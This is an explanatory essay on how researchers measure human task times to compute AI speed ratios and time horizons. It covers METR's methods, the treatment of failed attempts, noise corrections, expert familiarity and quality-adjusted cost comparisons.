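For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang and colleagues hired freelancers and recorded their work on tasks that AI agents also attempted. On the tasks that both groups completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast.

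Restricting the comparison to tasks that both sides completed keeps an agent that gave up after two minutes from looking very fast. But the ratio covers only the cases where the agent succeeded, and someone deciding whether to use an agent doesn't know in advance which cases those will be. Suppose ten tasks take a person 100 minutes each, and an agent spends 12 minutes on each but completes only six. On those six tasks the speed ratio is 8.3. If a person has to redo the other four from scratch, the whole batch takes 120 + 400 = 520 minutes, compared with 1,000 for a person working alone, and the ratio is 1.9.

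*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) timed people on office work at the level of a junior employee, assistant or intern. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu collected 1,715 requests involving documents, spreadsheets and presentations from people who do such work. Experts narrowed these to 595 that reflected a real office need and had a clear result. Three senior experts then voted on whether each task was long enough to be challenging but still feasible for a person under normal working conditions. The researchers chose the final 100 tasks from the 282 that received at least two of the three votes.

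People then did the tasks under an incentive scheme, without help from language models, and the researchers recorded their times. The mean was 2.32 hours, the median 2.03 and the maximum 8.35. The mean is only 14% higher than the median, whereas in GDPval, whose hours come from experts' own reports, it is about twice the median. The screening for feasible junior work probably removed many of the very long tasks that raise an average, but recorded times may also be less scattered than reported ones. Timing people on a sample of GDPval tasks would help separate the two explanations.

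All the AI models that Zhou and colleagues tested were faster and cheaper than the workers, but the models produced worse work. The human baseline scored 27.79 on the benchmark's automatic checks, and the best of five Chinese models scored 17.91. A speed ratio based on these times would compare imperfect human work with even less complete AI work. The human times would have been longer if the workers had kept going until their files passed more of the checks. The comparison also left out the strongest models from American companies, so the gap in quality is weak evidence about the best AI systems now available.

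The ban on language models makes the human times easier to interpret, because they are times for unaided work. But such baselines are becoming harder to collect. METR found in its study of developers that many no longer wanted to do some of their work without AI, and people used to these tools may be slower without them than they were before adopting them.

### What the clock counts

A recorded time can be elapsed time, which runs from start to finish, or active time, which leaves out breaks and waiting. Zhou and colleagues note that the median task in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours of active operation. With breaks and waiting included, the same task could easily take a whole morning.

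The difference matters most when people have to wait for a computer. Suppose an engineer works for two hours and then waits three hours for a model to train. An AI agent does the same work in half an hour but still has to wait three hours for the training.

| Human time | AI time | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours elapsed | 3.5 hours elapsed | 1.4 |
| 2 hours active | 0.5 hours active | 4 |
| 2 hours active | 3.5 hours elapsed | 0.6 |

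The top row is useful to someone waiting for the result, and the middle row to someone who wants to know how much labour the agent replaces. The bottom row mixes the two measures, which makes the agent look slower than the engineer. This mistake is easy to make because payroll records count working hours, while an agent's log usually shows only the start and end times.

The measured time also includes time spent getting used to the experiment. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 sessions and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this takes up half of a 10-minute session, an employee who handles such requests every day might need only five minutes, and the speed ratio against a one-minute AI run would drop from 10 to 5. On an eight-hour task, the same five minutes would be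 about 1% of the total. A short, untimed practice task would remove much of this overhead.

The baseliners also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to set up port forwarding, a way of redirecting network traffic. It is less clear that researchers should remove this time. Professionals look things up at work too, and a language model has a real advantage if it doesn't need to. But a person who does the same kind of task every week looks up less, which partly explains why outside contractors took so much longer than maintainers to fix METR's code.

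People may also work differently because researchers are recording them. Someone who knows a reviewer might watch the video will probably take fewer private breaks, which shortens the session, but may also check the work more carefully or get nervous, which lengthens it. Researchers could measure the net effect by recording a random half of the sessions and logging only the start and end of the others. However, they would have no recordings of the second group to check for cheating, which is a serious drawback because people can easily open AI tools in another window.

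### Tasks that take days or weeks

The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A session of that length fits into one working day, but much longer sessions quickly become impractical.

Cost is the most obvious obstacle. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Two attempts at every task would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time, which the post estimates would cost more than $1 million. That is more than $300 an hour, about five times the rough figure for METR's earlier sessions, which implies much more expensive people or a lot of additional costs. Failed attempts could account for part of the difference. On METR's longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. At a 50% success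 rate, two successes per task would require four attempts on average, or up to 6,400 hours for the set.

Even with enough money, timing people on a two-week task would be difficult. Few good professionals can leave their jobs for that long to act as baseliners, and those who can may not be typical. Over two weeks, people also take days off, answer messages and think about the problem away from their desks, so active time becomes hard to define, let alone record. And a person who starts a project as a newcomer may know it well by the end, so their total time reflects both novice and experienced speeds.

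This is why METR has estimated the human times for most of its long tasks, though the estimates have some basis in observed work. Each task in the original suite had been completed by at least one person, but often that person was on METR's staff or worked under looser conditions than in a proper session. Kwa and colleagues based their estimates partly on how long these trial runs took and partly on similar tasks that baseliners had completed.

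In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR writes that the human times for long tasks are more often "guesstimated" than measured. Cotra gives this as one reason not to take Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of about 12 hours literally. The estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Much of that width arose because the model had solved nearly everything in the suite, which left few tasks hard enough to show its limit.

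In November 2026, METR added harder tasks to its suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes an appendix on difficulty that covers both estimation and baselining. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones. It also describes the method as scoring each task by how long human testers took to finish it, which omits the suite's reliance on estimates. If any of the new tasks take much longer than an eight-hour session, probably nobody has timed a person doing them from start to finish.

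Another approach is to fix the time and measure how far people get, as RE-Bench does. METR used this approach again in a pilot published later that month, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active human time to make a training script run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models assigned at random, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

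The same calculation could compare an AI system with an unaided person. If people reach a certain score after eight hours and the system reaches it after 30 minutes, the speed ratio is 16. Nobody has to finish the task, so slow workers stay in the data and have less reason to quit. But the calculation assumes that people were still improving when the time ran out. If they had already reached their final score after five hours, the ratio should be 10. Researchers can check for this by saving the score at regular intervals.

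## Failed attempts, averages and noise in human times

A speed ratio needs a single human time for each task, called the task length, but a task may have several timed attempts. Those who succeed often take very different times, and some people never succeed. How researchers combine these results can matter as much as how carefully they timed the attempts.

### Five attempts, one number

Suppose five people try the same task. Three finish, after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and the other two quit after 8 hours without a solution. An AI system does the task in 5 minutes.

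| Rule | Task length | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two fastest successes | 1.5 hours | 18 |
| Geometric mean of the successes | 2 hours | 24 |
| Arithmetic mean of the successes | 2.33 hours | 28 |
| Median of all five attempts | 4 hours | 48 |
| Exponential model that counts the quits | 7.67 hours | 92 |

METR uses the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. For successes that took 1, 2 and 4 hours, this is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. A very slow attempt raises the geometric mean less than the arithmetic mean. If the slowest success had taken 32 hours instead of 4, the geometric mean would have risen to 4 hours and the arithmetic mean to 11.7. In its January 2026 note, METR says that using the arithmetic mean would raise its averages by about 25%.

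The arithmetic mean is the right one to multiply by a wage, because an employer with a hundred such tasks pays for the total hours. The geometric mean is closer to a typical attempt and suits analyses that use ratios of times, such as METR's. Anyone who converts METR's task lengths into dollars will therefore underestimate the total cost, by about a fifth if the 25% figure applies to their tasks.

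For their office benchmark, Zhou and colleagues assigned at least two people to each task, added a third when the first two times differed substantially, and averaged the two shortest valid times. They chose this rule to reduce the influence of unusually slow attempts, but it also biases the times downwards because a third attempt can lower the average but can't raise it. If the first two people take 1 and 4 hours, the average is 2.5 hours. A third person who takes 2 hours lowers it to 1.5, while one who takes 10 hours leaves it at 2.5.

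The human score in the same benchmark comes from the best submission for each task, whose author may not be one of the two fastest people. The human baseline can therefore combine the times of the fastest people with the score of someone slower. For most of the AI models, this hardly affects the conclusion that they were faster. But MiniMax M3 averaged 2.28 hours per task against 2.32 for people, a gap so small that its size depends largely on the averaging rule.

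### What a failed attempt reveals

The first three rows of the table leave out the two people who quit, although they did 16 of the 23 hours of work. Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can include them. It treats each quit as a censored attempt, meaning that the time needed to finish is unknown but more than 8 hours.

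The simplest version is the exponential model, in which anyone still working has the same chance of finishing in the next minute, however long they have worked already. If the mean time is m, a success after t hours contributes (1/m)e<sup>−t/m</sup> to the likelihood of the data, and a quit after t hours contributes e<sup>−t/m</sup>. For the five attempts, the product is m<sup>−3</sup>e<sup>−23/m</sup>, which is largest when

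m = (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 8) / 3 = 23/3 ≈ 7.7 hours

Part of the jump from 2 hours to 7.7 comes from comparing a geometric mean with an arithmetic one. An exponential distribution with a mean of 7.7 hours has a geometric mean of about 4.3, so counting the quits roughly doubles the geometric mean. The estimates also depend on the assumed distribution. With a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, the same five attempts give a geometric mean of about 4.9 hours and an arithmetic mean between 10 and 11. Five attempts are far too few to show which distribution is right.

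The METR note defends dropping failed attempts because many failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, but it accepts that survival analysis would make the measured task lengths longer. Whether the method would also make them more accurate depends on why people stopped.

The exponential model assumes that the people who quit had the same prospects as anyone else still working after 8 hours. This is reasonable if a time limit ended everyone's session at that point. Censoring is called informative when stopping is related to how much work remained. The correction can then mislead in either direction, and the recorded times can't be used to tell which. If the two people quit because they were stuck and would have needed 40 hours each in total, the true average is 17.4 hours, and 7.7 is too low. If they had submitted nearly correct solutions and needed only one more hour, the true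 average is 5 hours, and 7.7 is too high.

METR's reason for dropping failures is therefore stronger for some failures than for others. If someone's computer crashes after three hours, the crash is irrelevant to the task, but the attempt still shows that the task takes them more than three hours. Survival analysis handles this case well. It does worse with people who leave for a better-paid task, because they are more likely to leave when progress is slow. If someone misreads the instructions and spends three hours on the wrong problem, that time is little evidence of how long the task takes, so dropping the attempt is sensible. Researchers can treat these cases differently if they record why each attempt ended.

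The figure of 23/3 hours also has a meaning that doesn't depend on the exponential model or on why people quit. If a company gives the task to one such person after another until someone finishes, each attempt takes 4.6 hours on average and 3 in 5 succeed, so the company pays for an average of 4.6 / 0.6 = 7.7 hours per finished task. This is often the most relevant figure for a cost ratio, as long as the AI system's failures are counted in the same way. If the AI system succeeds in only half of its 5-minute runs, it needs an average of 10 minutes per success, and the speed ratio is 46 instead of 92.

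### From task lengths to a time horizon

METR turns task lengths into a time horizon with a logistic model. In its March 2026 note, METR gives the probability that an AI model succeeds at a task of length t in a form equivalent to

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here h is the AI model's 50% time horizon, since P is one half when t equals h, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which is roughly METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the predicted success rate is 82% on one-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks, and the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. Each AI model typically attempts each task eight times. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

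The formula treats t as exactly known, whether it comes from several timed successes or one person's guess. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR typically had about four human attempts per task, and that it used an expert's estimate as the length of 29% of the 228 tasks.

In a reanalysis published in November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, so a 12-hour horizon would become about 15 to 18 hours.

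The change is much smaller than in the five-person example, probably because many of METR's baseliners gave up early, and a short failed attempt contains little information. If the two people who failed in the example had quit after one hour instead of eight, the exponential estimate would have been 3 hours, only 29% more than the arithmetic mean of the successes.

Failed attempts can also serve as a baseline themselves. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses METR's logistic curve for its human baseliners and defines an AI model's horizon as the longest task on which it is more reliable than they are. By this measure, GPT-5 beat the baseliners on tasks of up to 4.5 hours, although its 50% horizon was only 2.3 hours. If each success curve is written as a straight line in log-odds, α − β log t, the two lines cross at

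log t = (α<sub>AI</sub> − α<sub>human</sub>) / (β<sub>AI</sub> − β<sub>human</sub>)

For Claude Opus 4.5 the two slopes were almost equal, so the denominator was close to zero and the lines crossed at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. According to the post, this number should not be taken literally. On the fitted curve, people succeeded at only about 22% of METR's longest tasks. If better-motivated people had succeeded about twice as often, the horizon would have been 35.9 minutes, so the result depends almost entirely on how often people failed.

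### How noise lengthens the longest tasks

The March note also measures how noisy the human times are. For tasks with several successes, METR compared the times with one another and found that 80% of single attempts took between about a third and three times the task's true length. For tasks that had both an estimate and later timed successes, 80% of the estimates were between a quarter and four times the true length.

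Averaging reduces this noise. In METR's model, the 80% range shrinks from a factor of about 2.7 for one attempt to about 1.65 for the geometric mean of four. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that the attempts share, such as the error from leaving out failed attempts. The figure for estimates may also be too optimistic for the hardest tasks, because METR could check estimates only on tasks that someone had completed.

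Among the longest tasks, recorded times that are too long and too short don't cancel out. Suppose 40 tasks take 4 hours and 10 take 16 hours, and in each group 80% of the recorded times are right, 10% are four times too long and 10% are four times too short. Twelve tasks then have a recorded time of 16 hours, but four of these really take 4 hours. An AI model that always solves 4-hour tasks and solves 16-hour tasks half the time would solve 8 of the 12. Its success rate at 16 hours would appear to be 67% instead of 50%, and its horizon would look too long.

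Only one 16-hour task has a recorded time of 4 hours, because there were fewer long tasks to begin with. Hard tasks with recorded times that are too short do make the estimated 80% horizon too short, because the AI model's failures on them count as failures on short tasks and make it look less reliable than it is.

METR estimated the effect in two ways. Capping every task length at 8 hours lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%. The other method, called SIMEX, adds more noise to the human times, measures how much the horizons change, and extrapolates back to times without noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the fitted trend implies that doubling the noise variance multiplies the horizon by about 1.57, so removing the noise would divide it by the same factor, lowering it from 12 hours to about 7.6. Across versions of the analysis with METR's usual curve, the reduction was 25–40%, but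 METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

The correction also depends on the kind of error. A timed attempt scatters around the true length, as in the example with 50 tasks. But an expert making an estimate may be able to tell only that a task belongs to a group that averages 16 hours, and write down 16 for every task in the group. The individual figures are then wrong but not too long on average. Statisticians call this Berkson error. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that SIMEX can't distinguish it from ordinary noise and corrects too much when it is present. METR estimated the length of most of its longest tasks, so the reduction of 25–40% may be too large.

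Zhao's results show how much the source of the human times can matter. Zhao examines whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls over the course of a task, measured in human time. Under Zhao's assumptions, METR's newer data pointed to a rising risk for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks with timed human attempts. Zhao couldn't establish whether the difference came from errors in the human times or from differences between the tasks.

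### Why trends are more reliable than levels

Counting failed attempts lengthens horizons, while removing noise from the human times shortens them. If both corrections applied in full to Claude Opus 4.6, multiplying them would put its horizon between 23% lower and 10% higher than the published one. This estimate is crude because the corrections probably interact, but the published figure may be closer to the truth than either correction alone suggests.

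Other choices matter as much. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered the same horizon by 40%, and fitting other reasonable curves lowered it by up to 35%. Cotra counted only 19 tasks that should take people more than 8 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few long tasks, a handful of bad estimates could change the horizon noticeably.

The trend is steadier because it comes from a second step. Moss (2026) explains in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR first fits a horizon for each AI model, then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates. The slope gives a doubling time of about four months on the data Moss used. At that pace, raising every horizon by 28–47% means AI reaches any given horizon only six to ten weeks earlier, and the doubling time hardly changes.

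Even an error that grows with task length has little effect on the doubling time measured over the whole period. METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the shortest times are right and the error grows steadily until the longest times are double their true values, the true span is 12.3 doublings, and the true doubling time is 8% longer than the measured one.

The same error distorts the measured doubling time more over a shorter period. A rise in the horizon from 1 hour to 12 hours is 3.6 doublings. If the true final horizon is 6 hours, the rise is only 2.6 doublings, and the true doubling time is 39% longer than the measured one. According to the METR January note, Tom Cunningham of METR pointed out that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of long tasks could lead researchers to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

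Some of the known biases vary with task length. METR's noise correction lowers the 50% horizons of later models but hardly changes those of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so applying it would make the recent trend less steep. Dropping failed attempts probably makes the measured trend too shallow, because people fail more often on long tasks, so the recorded times for those tasks are likely to be the most understated.

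The bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test for would also make the measured trend too flat. If METR's stronger baseliners did the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than average baseliners would have taken, and AI models have improved faster than the chart shows. Testing this requires data on who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR for. Researchers could then compare baseliners on the tasks they had in common and adjust for differences in speed.

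A reliable past trend doesn't guarantee a reliable forecast. Moss fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data and found that they matched the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Human time and difficulty for AI

A time horizon is easiest to interpret if equal ratios of human time correspond to equal steps in difficulty for AI, as METR's formula assumes. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's results for 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a curve that could bend but never fall.

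Their curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did. It mainly changed the estimates for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era, and moved some outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. It made little difference for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

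The flat region could partly reflect the time that METR's baseliners spent getting used to the experiment on short tasks. That time may have little to do with how hard a task is for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian can't test this explanation because they assume that the human times are well measured. Timing people again on the same tasks, after they have practised with the interface, would show whether the flat region shrinks.

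Human time also leaves a lot of the variation in difficulty unexplained. When an AI model attempted the same task several times, it either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. METR's approach, with one slope for all models and independent runs, would predict about 60%. So an AI model may always solve one two-hour task and never solve another, and its average success rate on two-hour tasks doesn't show this difference.

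The differences between kinds of work are even larger. According to METR's January note, AI time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because the models perceive images poorly. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that, even within software, the nearly straight relationship continues beyond 30 hours, where METR's data ended.

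## Who counts as the expert, and at what quality

Averaging several attempts reduces the noise in a measured human time, but researchers still have to decide whose attempts to average. In the invented task, an AI system takes 5 minutes and an outside professional takes 6 hours. The table adds invented times for other people.

| Person doing the task | Time | Speed ratio | Who needs this ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
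| Beginner | 15 hours | 180 | Someone who would otherwise have to learn how to do it |
| Outside professional | 6 hours | 72 | A company that would otherwise hire a contractor |
| Leading specialist | 3 hours | 36 | Anyone asking whether AI is faster than the best people |
| Person who already knows the project | 40 minutes | 8 | A team deciding whether to hand over its own work |
| Outside professional with an AI assistant | 90 minutes | 18 | A company that already uses AI and might remove the person |

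All five ratios could be correct at once. The relevant one depends on who would do the work if the AI system didn't. Cost ratios can vary less than speed ratios, because faster people often charge more.

### Skill and familiarity

People can be fast because they are good at that kind of work or because they know the project. Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean information that experienced employees rely on but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts lack. For example, a software package's maintainer may guess the cause of a bug from past bugs, and may know whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough fix.

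METR's baseliners know less about the project than ordinary employees do, which lengthens their times, but they are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens them. METR designed its tasks to need little context, so the lack of it should matter less on those tasks than in a real company, where a junior engineer often needs weeks to contribute anything of value.

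The time labels in SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks used to test BRIDGE, assume an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that their own contractors took longer than the labels, especially on the easiest issues. Understating the time mainly for short tasks makes the trend in horizons look too steep, as would overstating it for long ones. In the first version of their paper, horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks for models from about the same period. They suspect that the labels explain the difference.

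A baseline can also consist of exceptionally fast people. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) studied 50 problems from Project Euler, a website where people solve mathematical puzzles by programming. For each problem, they took the geometric mean of the five fastest human times. They used the fastest times because the site counts time from the moment it publishes a problem, so a slower time may only mean that someone started the next day. They acknowledge that this baseline probably underestimates how long strong solvers generally take.

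Using typical solvers rather than the fastest ones as the baseline could make a large difference. If 100 people solved a problem and their times varied about as much as those of METR's baseliners, the five fastest would take about a fifth as long as the typical solver. Measured against the fastest five, the strongest AI systems that Holmes and Schmitt examined had time horizons of roughly 2.5 to 4.3 hours. If typical solvers took five times as long, the same results would give horizons of about 12 to 22 hours when measured against typical solvers.

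### Contractors and maintainers on the same issues

METR's finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers is the best-known evidence on familiarity, but it comes from a very small experiment. Kwa and colleagues collected five recent issues from one of METR's internal code repositories and split one into two. They recorded how long the maintainers took to resolve each issue and asked outside contractors to attempt some of them.

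Maintainers then graded the solutions as they would a colleague's work. A solution scored 1 if they could add it to the code as it was, 0.75 if it had small flaws but was still acceptable, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if the approach was wrong. Only four issues have times for both groups.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
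| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | 76 min | 1 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| 9-2 (slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 13.8 | 64 min | 1 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min | 0.75 |

The lowest ratio, 5.7, comes from the only solution that the maintainers couldn't accept. Finishing that work properly would have taken the contractor longer, so the ratio is too low for a comparison at equal quality. On the three issues where both groups produced acceptable work, contractors took 14 to 19 times as long as maintainers.

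Contractors needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than maintainers on every issue, about 80 minutes on average. This difference varies much less than the ratio of their time to maintainers' time, so it looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the repository than a general slowness. Kwa and colleagues report that contractors often had to ask basic questions about the repository's tools and techniques, such as "what is DVC?", and a person needs to learn that only once.

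For longer tasks, it matters whether unfamiliarity adds a fixed amount of time or multiplies it. A maintainer spent 235 minutes on one of the issues that has no contractor time. If unfamiliarity adds 80 minutes, a contractor would need 315 minutes, only 1.3 times as long. If it multiplies the time by 10, the contractor would need 39 hours. Four pairs of times are too few to tell which is right, especially when three of the maintainers' times are 5 minutes. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving the same contractor several issues from one repository in a row and measuring how quickly the gap closes. Until that is done, dividing an eight-hour contractor time by 10 is not a sound way to estimate how long an insider would take.

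Kwa and colleagues also ran three AI models on the issues: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Judging by METR's other tasks, the models' success rates were roughly what one would expect from the contractors' times, and much lower than one would expect from the maintainers' times. Issue 11, for example, required simple comments in ten files. It took a maintainer 5 minutes, but no model completed it in about 30 runs.

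A two-hour time horizon is therefore better read as two hours of work for a skilled newcomer than for someone who knows the code. The contractors, who were new to the code, often struggled because they didn't know the tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of the codebase. The match between the models and the contractors may not hold for newer models or other repositories.

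Whether an AI agent is faster than a person can depend on who the person is. If an agent resolved issue 1 in 8 minutes, it would be 10 times as fast as the contractor but only 0.6 times as fast as the maintainer. The maintainer would also have to check the result. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to grade a submission, and 5 minutes to do an easy issue themselves. If they also had to redo 3 submissions in 10, they would spend 3.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 5 minutes per issue, which saves no time. Easy issues were quicker to grade than the average, so maintainers would probably save a little time on them.

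Using outside graders wouldn't help much. Contractors took 8 minutes per submission, and their scores correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6, compared with about 0.9 among maintainers.

### Twelve accountants and a perfect score

Most of the human work in the maintainers' experiment was at least acceptable, but most of it was unacceptable in Barton's October 2026 accounting study, and this had a large effect on the published cost ratio.

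The 12 participants were licensed accountants with about five and a half years of experience on average. Each worked through four scenarios without AI, based on the month-end close, in which accountants complete and check a company's books for the month. They had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. The original plan was to measure how much AI helped the accountants, but Claude Opus 5 got perfect scores on its own, which left no room for improvement.

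The tasks were simplified from a benchmark that *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) introduced in July. The original tasks were designed to defeat AI models, so they had accumulated requirements that were realistic but easy to miss. These requirements also built on one another, and a single overlooked number could ruin a score. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and had never seen the company's books.

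Individual scores averaged 37% and ranged from 0% to about 90%. Before the study, the task writers expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. Barton calls the participants junior, but five and a half years of experience and a licence would make some of them mid-level at many firms, and by that standard they did worse than expected.

Barton reports the cost per criterion met, where each criterion is a point that a grader checks. At the US median wage for accountants, each criterion met cost $10.35 for a person and $0.21 for Claude, a ratio of 49. A low score raises the human cost on this measure, just as a long working time does. If the accountants had met all the criteria in the same time, instead of 37% of them, each criterion would have cost 0.37 × $10.35 = $3.83, and the ratio would have been 18. The published ratio of 49 is therefore a factor of about 18 for cheaper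 work multiplied by a factor of 2.7 for more accurate work.

| Human score, with time and pay unchanged | Cost per criterion met | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (expected for juniors) | $12.77 | 61 |
| 37% (observed) | $10.35 | 49 |
| 55% (expected for mid-level accountants) | $6.96 | 33 |
| 90% (about the best observed) | $4.26 | 20 |
| 100% | $3.83 | 18 |

The bottom row isn't a corrected estimate, because the accountants would probably have needed more time to get everything right. If they had needed 2.7 times as long, the ratio would be 49 again. But familiarity with the books could raise the score without adding time. An accountant who closes the same books every month knows where the awkward items are, and a colleague can often answer in a minute what would take an hour to find in the files.

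Cost per criterion also gives the accountants credit for partly correct work, which an employer might not. A results table with a third of its entries right is worth less than a third as much as a correct one, and may be worth nothing if nobody knows which entries are right. None of the accountants reached a full score, so the cost ratio has no finite value if only perfect work counts. Claude got everything right in all 20 of its attempts. It was clearly more accurate on these tasks, but the size of its cost advantage depends heavily on what partly correct work is worth.

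Mercor recruits experts and sells data and evaluations based on their work to AI developers. The company told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that better models increase the demand for specialised human knowledge, and announces that Mercor now offers its training and evaluation services to other businesses.

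Mercor benefits if its customers' models look good, but it also needs experts to have something left to teach them, so its interests don't point to an obvious bias in the results. Barton acknowledges the study's limits, including that the tasks tested what models do best, such as searching files and following detailed instructions, and left out client communication. A more serious problem is that the tasks came from a benchmark built to be difficult. Timing the same accountants on a few ordinary month-end closes, at companies they know, would show how much of the gap comes from the tasks and the setting.

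### Comparing times at equal quality

Most professional work has no fixed duration because people can trade time for quality. A lawyer can write a usable memo in an hour or a careful one in an eight-hour day. An AI system that writes a memo in five minutes is 12 times as fast if its memo resembles the usable one and about 100 times as fast if it resembles the careful one, so the speed ratio means little until someone judges the memo's quality. Researchers can handle this by setting a pass mark, calculating the cost per success, or fixing the time and comparing the results.

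A pass mark, such as METR's target scores, turns every attempt into a success or a failure, and its level matters a great deal. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tests AI agents on 45 tasks that involve completing audit documents. All eleven models met more than 85% of the criteria on average, but the best, Claude Opus 5.5, met every criterion in only 69% of its runs. If only flawless documents count, even this model's cost per finished document is about 45% higher than its cost per run.

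A strict pass mark is appropriate when an error is expensive or hard to find. If a reviewer can fix the last few points in two minutes, a strict mark makes the AI system look much worse than it is. Researchers should apply the same mark to the human experts. The accountants in Mercor's study would have failed a mark that Claude passed every time, and on other tasks the experts could pass where the AI system fails.

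Cost per success then includes failed attempts. Holmes and Schmitt divide the total number of tokens, the units of text that a model generates, across all attempts at a problem by the number of correct answers. They chose this over the average for successful attempts because that average would favor a model that guesses. A model that immediately commits to one plan finishes quickly when the plan is right, and the average would exclude the attempts where the plan was wrong.

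In their data, the median failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one. Suppose a model succeeds in half of its runs, using 10,000 tokens for each success and 25,000 for each failure. It then uses 35,000 tokens per correct answer on average, 3.5 times as many as the successful run alone.

That study makes no equivalent correction for the human solvers. The five fastest solvers all succeeded, and the site doesn't record the hours of people who tried and gave up. Failed attempts therefore count toward the AI cost but not the human cost, which makes people look more efficient. Using cost per success also assumes that someone can tell at once which attempt succeeded. Project Euler checks answers automatically, but an accountant's employer would have to pay for the checking.

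Fixing the time avoids having to decide what counts as success. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues) compared people and AI agents on the seven research engineering problems described earlier, using several time budgets. The human results came from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, both from 2024. When both sides had a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

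For the longest budget, 32 hours, Wijk and colleagues took the best score from separate eight-hour attempts by four experts. The agents could also split their hours into many separate attempts. Splitting a budget this way is fair when a program scores every attempt, as it did here. It would be less fair for a legal memo, where choosing the best of many drafts takes expert time.

The results show why there may be no single speed ratio. Suppose a person and an AI system work on the same problem and their scores rise as follows.

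| Score | Person reaches it after | AI system reaches it after | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 hours | 15 minutes | 8 |
| 50 | 5 hours | 5 hours | 1 |
| 70 | 8 hours | Never | None |

A study that stopped at a score of 20 would report that the AI system was 8 times as fast, even though a client who needed a 70 would still have to hire the person. Models have since improved so much that the number of hours people needed to overtake the 2024 agents is now only of historical interest. But any comparison made at a single score or time budget can still mislead in this way.

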